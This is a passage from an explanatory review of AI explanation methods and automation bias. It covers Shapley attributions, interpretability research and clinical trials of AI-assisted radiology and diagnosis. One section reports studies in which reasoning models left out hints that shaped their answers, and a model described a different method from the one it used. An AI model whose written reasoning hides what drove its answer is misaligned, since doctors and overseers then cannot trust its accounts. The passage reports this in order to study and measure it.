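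A worst case over all possible models might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, differing only in their random starting point, and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing, both on which direction to change a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

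Despite these results, Shapley values still divide up the gap between a prediction and an average, and they are reliable for linear models. But they can mislead people who read more into them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result, a conclusion that such values can't support in general.

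They recommend a simpler approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, change that input and run the model many times. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays. This approach works on any model that people can run, even if its workings are secret, but someone has to suspect that an input matters before they can test it.

### Whether an LLM's written reasoning can be trusted

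An LLM can give its reasons in ordinary language, and many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The model generates this reasoning as text, and the text can leave out something that determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested for such omissions. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning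 that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

A model's explanation of its answer can describe a different method from the one it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and combining them gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

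A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. A professor's opinion is simple enough that a model can adopt it without mentioning it. All the models tested in these studies are now old, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

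Medical records are full of simple hints. If a referral letter mentions a suspected clot, an LLM might repeat that suspicion but justify its answer entirely from the blood results. The doctor would then seem to have two independent reasons to suspect a clot when there was only one. The doctor could detect this by deleting the remark and rerunning the model several times, to allow for chance variation between answers.

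### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these problems by studying the computation inside a network. For years this was difficult because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use overlapping patterns of neuron activity to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and they trained additional networks to separate those concepts.

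In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was mostly a mistake. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

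Experiments support at least part of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons did mix unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A fact was usually spread over many neurons, but most of them represented something related to it.

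Researchers can already trace some simple behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons that handled separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

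Explaining one clinical recommendation is much harder, partly because of the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token (a word or piece of a word) for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. At the higher figure, a 300-word treatment plan, which is around 400 tokens, involves about 114 million neuron values.

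A single recommendation within the plan might depend on far fewer, as verb agreement does. But grammar and state capitals are easy cases, because researchers know in advance which steps a correct answer requires. Nobody has a list of the steps required to decide whether a frail patient with three illnesses should have an operation. A surgeon would also want to know whether the model gave infection the right weight, and knowing that a neuron represents "infection" doesn't settle that. And a hospital that rents access to a commercial model usually can't see its neurons, so secrecy can prevent an explanation even where the science has advanced.

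### The case for models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that courts and hospitals shouldn't need research on explaining black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the predictions, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, needs no separate explanation because users can see how it reaches each prediction.

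Rudin's main example is a set of rules that could replace COMPAS. The rules predict a new arrest within two years if the person has more than three previous offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. On data from a Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anybody can check them, and a defendant in Rodríguez's position could see whether a wrong answer affected the prediction. People can also see that the rules count youth and sex against a defendant, which they may well object to.

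*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of death by adding up separate effects, most of which a doctor can view as a curve for one characteristic. It ranked patients about as well as a random forest. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send low-risk patients home would have endangered those with asthma. Doctors could see the error in this model and remove it, but a neural network trained on the same records could have contained it without anyone noticing.

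One objection is that readable models can be less accurate. The evidence for this is mixed when the data has only a few columns, as a court's does, and in the Fragile Families Challenge a simple regression predicted nearly as well as the winning models. The objection is much stronger for images and text. A radiologist can't make sense of a rule about the brightness of one pixel the way a judge can make sense of a rule about age. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of an image with examples from the training data, so that the user can look at both. But the network still computes how similar they are, and its reasons for rating them as similar are as hard to recover as before.

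The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), questions whether medicine should demand reasons at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argues that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation. His argument is persuasive for a model that a hospital has tested on its own patients, but less so for the pneumonia model. Asthma patients did die less often in the records, so an ordinary accuracy test would have marked the model's prediction of lower risk as correct. A trial that let the model decide whom to send home might have exposed the mistake, but it would have put patients at risk.

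Sánchez favours readable models over post-hoc rationales because they show how the model actually works, but a readable model can still work badly. A points table trained on medical costs would underrate how sick Black patients are, just as the commercial care-management program did. Someone reading the table would see "previous medical costs" among the inputs and might ask why, but they could not tell from the table alone how much harm it did.

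## How people come to follow wrong advice or reject right advice

When the explanation for a model's advice is missing or misleading, staff have to judge the advice by what they know of the case and the system. The first research on how people make such judgments came from aviation. By the 1990s, computers on airliners were planning routes, monitoring the engines and flying the plane, and psychologists had begun to study the mistakes people make when using these systems.

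A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a nurse makes a commission error by starting treatment because of a false sepsis flag, and an omission error by overlooking a septic patient because no flag appeared.

### The same task with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They also had to respond correctly to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

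Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
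| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy to notice and the aid caused the omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

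The aid still helped overall, because students gained about 11 correct responses from it and lost about 6. But they would have got 88 right by following its advice every time, so their own judgement added almost nothing to it.

### Why people stop checking

People with several tasks may pay less attention to whatever the system seems to be covering. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that attention plays a large part in automation bias. They linked this bias to complacency, in which people monitor an automatic system too little, usually because other tasks compete for their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Skitka's results fit this only partly, because students with the aid were no better at following the target and did not find the work easier. Any attention they saved on the gauges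 didn't visibly help them elsewhere.

People who make commission errors might overlook the contrary evidence, or they might see it and trust the computer more. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an engine failure in which the flight computer indicated that one engine had failed and the gauges indicated the other. The students read how often each source was right, then chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no clear preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flying task had not looked at the gauges. Weighing two sources is much easier on paper than in flight, though, so real pilots might still discount a gauge they had seen.

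Checking also takes time, and it finds fewer errors as a system gets better. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. Finding each error then takes 20 minutes on average if one recommendation in ten is wrong, and more than three hours if one in a hundred is. A busy doctor who has found nothing for weeks may well stop checking. People can stop checking without overestimating the system. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

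People can also anchor on a risk score, which means their own estimate stays too close to the number they saw first. A doctor who would have estimated a 10% risk might say 20% after seeing a score of 30%. That could be sensible, because the score may contain information the doctor lacks. It is a bias if the doctor would have moved just as far towards a number with no information in it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time to decide.

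Finally, people may feel that checking is no longer their job. The students who most felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, though the feeling may not have caused the errors. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. When Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, the pairs made about as many errors of each kind. If two people each caught 40% of a system's errors independently, together they would catch 64%. The pairs may have done no better because the second student also had arithmetic problems to do, or because people often make less effort in groups. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

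### When correcting the system takes effort

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control where the errors were.

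Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra effort made workers reject fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Requiring workers to type the correct figure would still do harm where missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

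Two other changes had no clear effect. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made little difference to how they treated the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy either. Ten tables may be too few for people to become complacent, and the bonus was only 75 pence.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. This pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the workers could explain it.

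Some errors got through because people could not recognise them. Workers caught 82% of typing mistakes and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Reading more carefully would probably not have helped them catch many more of the accounting errors.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate than they would have been on their own.

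### When a person improves on the system

Suppose a system gives the right advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. A user accepts 95% of the right advice and gets the case wrong whenever they reject right advice. The user also catches and corrects 40% of the wrong advice. The user then gets 855 cases right by accepting right advice and 40 by correcting wrong advice. Together they get 89.5% of cases right, slightly less than the 90% the system gets right alone.

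To put this generally, let q be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice the user accepts, and c the share of wrong advice the user corrects. Then

team accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × c.

The team beats the system when the errors the user corrects outnumber the errors the user introduces, which means (1 − q) × c > q × (1 − a). Rearranged, the condition is

c > (1 − a) × q/(1 − q).

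In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 9, so the user must correct more than 45% of the wrong advice. The requirement rises steeply as the system improves.

| System is right | Share of errors a user must correct to break even, if they reject 5% of right advice |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

Once the system is right more than about 95.2% of the time, this user lowers accuracy even if they catch every error. If the system is right 99% of the time, a user who catches every error can reject at most about 1% of its right advice without lowering accuracy.

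Because so much of the advice is right, rejecting even a small share of it causes many errors. In the first example, the user accepted 60 wrong recommendations and rejected 45 right ones. An auditor would see more over-reliance than under-reliance and might tell staff to be more sceptical. If staff then caught 60% of wrong recommendations instead of 40%, but accepted 90% of right ones instead of 95%, the team's accuracy would fall to 87%.

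The same formula applies to Skitka's students. They accepted about 94% of the aid's right advice, so they needed to correct 41% of its errors to match its accuracy. They corrected 47%, which made them slightly more accurate than the aid.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. It also assumes that rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong decision, but a doctor who rejects one good treatment may choose another good one. Finally, it compares the team only with the system, not with the user alone. If the user alone would have been right 80% of the time, the system has greatly improved that person's decisions, even though the team does slightly worse than the system would on its own.

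### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made both comparisons across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. A positive g means the combination did better.

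| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

On average, AI helped people, but using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have worked better still. The gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant, although the difference between creative tasks and choices was.

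The results differed depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. This fits the break-even condition, because a weaker person working with a stronger system must catch more errors than they are likely to recognise. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

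| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong AI answers to reach 90% accuracy on the birds. On the reviews, they must have replaced at least 4 of every 73 right AI answers with wrong ones.

The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict what will happen when radiologists read mammograms with AI or doctors make diagnoses with an LLM. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. If a hospital has legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person alone, and it favours the person with AI.

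Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

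### When the user also supplies the information

In the formula, the system's accuracy is fixed, but a chatbot's accuracy depends partly on what the user types. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public dealt with medical scenarios. Three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of the scenarios when the researchers entered them directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without AI.

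In a written test case, a clinician has already included the facts that matter. Someone with a headache may not think to mention that it came on suddenly, and without a follow-up question, the model's answer will be based on a case that lacks this fact. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models had the knowledge needed to generate such questions, but that their training gave no incentive to do so.

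Users may also have received the right answer and failed to pick it out or believe it. Telling these explanations apart would require counting how often the right condition appeared in the conversations, which the two percentages don't measure. If it seldom appeared, the model should ask better questions. If it appeared often, the problem is how the model presents its answers. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both tasks, but a developer can find out only by testing them with ordinary users.

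### When accepting advice is a bias

Suppose a nurse and a system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The system is right on 90 and the nurse on 70. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 5, so they disagree on the remaining 30, and the system is right on 25 of those. A nurse who cannot tell these 25 from the other 5 should follow the system every time. The nurse will then accept ten wrong answers, but any other policy would be expected to produce more mistakes.

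Many studies would nevertheless count some or all of those ten as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) says that accepting everything from an accurate system is not appropriate reliance, even if it improves performance, because the user is merely complying. But following the better source is a reasonable decision rather than a bias when one can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice, even though such a nurse can't catch the system's errors.

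Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the system's, and ask how often an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the system. They then measure separately the harm from following the system too often or too rarely and the harm from following it in the wrong cases.

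For example, suppose the patients' charts contain enough information to settle all 30 disagreements. An ideal nurse would follow the system in 25 of them and get 95 of the 100 cases right. A real nurse follows it in 24, chosen more or less at random, and can expect to get 86 right. An ideal nurse limited to following it 24 times would get 94 right. Of the nine cases separating the real nurse from the ideal, one comes from following the system too seldom and eight from choosing the wrong cases. Following the system every time would bring the real nurse up to 90, but reaching 95 requires a better way of telling when the system is wrong.

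To show that advice causes errors, an experiment has to compare similar people on the same cases with and without the advice, as Skitka's did. To count over-reliance case by case, researchers also need to know what each person answered before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone had the right answer and changed it to match wrong advice. If the person and the system agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. But asking for an answer first may change the result, because it makes people think about the case before they see the advice. To show that people favour a computer's advice because it comes from a computer, the experiment must also offer equally reliable advice from another source.

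People's behaviour can also change as they use algorithmic advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. In many trials, a doctor sees the advice for some patients but not for others. If the doctor has come to depend on the advice, their decisions without it may get worse, which would make the advice look more useful than it is.

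They recommend that different people start receiving the advice at different times. Suppose that, after six months, doctors who have never had the advice are right 78% of the time, doctors seeing it for the first time 85%, and doctors who have had it throughout 80%. The advice initially improves accuracy by 7 percentage points, but habituation reduces that gain by 5 points. A trial that compared only the long-term users with the doctors who never had the advice would find a gain of 2 points. It would not reveal the larger initial benefit, so nobody would know to look for growing automation bias or for doctors who had begun to ignore the alerts.

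## What happens when clinicians use AI advice

The flying and emissions experiments used students and online workers, and specialists might be harder to mislead. Researchers have also tested doctors. They have most often tested radiologists, because a biopsy or later scan usually shows whether a reading was right.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for breast images, which guide what doctors do next. The researchers chose a category to show with each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

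| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the five most experienced radiologists got more than half of their mammogram ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. These five had worked for more than 15 years on average. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

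The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes any benefit from correct advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study did not include readings without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

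Over all 40 images, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time, the middle group 64% and the most experienced group 71%. Anyone who copied the system every time would have been right on 70%, so only the most experienced radiologists did better than the system, and only slightly.

### When the AI misses a cancer

A program can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial program that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms on which it raised a false alarm.

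The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Because the same people read the same images with and without AI, this is better evidence of omission errors than a comparison between right and wrong advice would be.

On the 14 false alarms, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, so they recalled fewer healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious when they worked unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had marked three regions. It had scored those regions 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and such low scores may have reassured the readers.

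The order of the readings could also explain both changes, because every reader worked without AI first. If readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, as they did. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown whether the order was responsible.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. The lower rate suggests that readers searched a little less, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found unaided. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked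 it.

Taib and colleagues want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding prompts, because readers took a median of 25 seconds on images with no prompts and 34 seconds on images with four or more. Lowering a program's threshold would reduce missed cancers but add prompts, so reducing missed cancers without adding prompts probably requires a better model.

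### Time pressure

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some DNA tests are unreliable when there are too few tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, and again two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. Each time, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

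The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of 25% switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI. At this cut-off, the AI's influence therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell.

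The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice overturned correct judgements in more than 7% of the cases where the AI was wrong. But some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt even without AI advice, and no group repeated the task without it to measure how often that happens.

Time pressure did not make wrong AI estimates overturn correct judgements more often. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The experts did rely on the AI somewhat more under time pressure, with their average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it). The mean error in the overturned judgements was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance. A countdown also differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory,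 which comes from a long queue of samples.

Giving the AI about half the weight can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is about right when advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though by less.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

An LLM usually gives reasons for its advice, which might help a doctor notice mistakes or might make the mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Qazi and colleagues gave half of the doctors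 the original recommendations and the other half a version in which they had put serious errors into three of the six.

Physicians graded each doctor's diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the errors.

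Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information has this effect. A doctor who receives another patient's blood results by mistake will also reach worse conclusions, and nobody would call that automation bias. Qazi and colleagues compared good and bad advice from the same source, so their result doesn't show that doctors trusted the advice because it came from an AI.

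An earlier experiment on chest X-rays did vary the stated source of the advice. Gaube and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, some of it wrong, but the researchers told participants that some of it came from an AI and the rest from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as AI advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. When the advice was wrong, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave an incorrect diagnosis.

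The objection is therefore right about the psychology, at least for X-rays, because the doctors followed bad advice whoever it seemed to come from. Attitudes to the AI label also vary. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, doctors rated advice with the AI label above advice with the human label. They were most accurate when the AI advice came with a mark on the image. But whether doctors trust a program more than a colleague matters little to a hospital, because a faulty program can give the same wrong advice to every doctor there, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few who ask.

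Doctors sometimes agree with wrong AI advice because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. An AI assistant generated suggestions during every consultation but displayed them in only some, chosen at random. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 55.8% figure therefore includes many errors that doctors would have made without the assistant. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

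### Clinicians who resist wrong advice

Some experienced clinicians seem to rarely follow wrong AI advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which primary care physicians stayed as accurate as before when given bad AI advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to it more. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that people without medical expertise deferred most when an LLM wrote the explanation, and were then more confident in their wrong answers. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists also found low reliance on AI.

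Relying less on AI advice protects people when the advice is wrong, but it also means they benefit less when it is right. In the research MIT describes, clinicians' accuracy improved less with an LLM's explanations than with any other kind of explanation tested. Whether low reliance is better overall depends on how often the model is right.

Another study is too small to add much evidence for the effect of experience, though its results seem to support it. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge whether children had autism, with and without software that suggested an answer. When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

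### The Swedish mammography trial

These experiments all used test cases, so nobody's care depended on the answers. The best evidence from real care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Sánchez summarises the earlier ones.

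| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result was within that limit but did not prove a reduction. The AI group also needed 44% less reading work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method.

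Sensitivity in this trial is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Each group had about 53,000 women, and the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen much further, so most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or never. Finding a dangerous cancer years early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits either possibility. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so we can't tell from it how many of these women benefited.

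Other trials of AI that reads medical images have found gains. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured cancer or deaths. How regular use affects a doctor's skill without AI is a separate question. In four stroke centres, software that detected a blocked artery on a scan and alerted the team reduced the time to start removing the clot by about 11 minutes.

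Earlier software for mammograms did less well. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that US hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection and insurers paid for it, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit. This is a good reason to want trials like MASAI for each new program.

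### What high error rates do to the estimates

The MASAI and eye-tracking results can both be true. Some MASAI radiologists may well have overlooked cancers because the AI had not marked them. The 80.5% sensitivity already accounts for any such misses, so the AI must have helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to miss.

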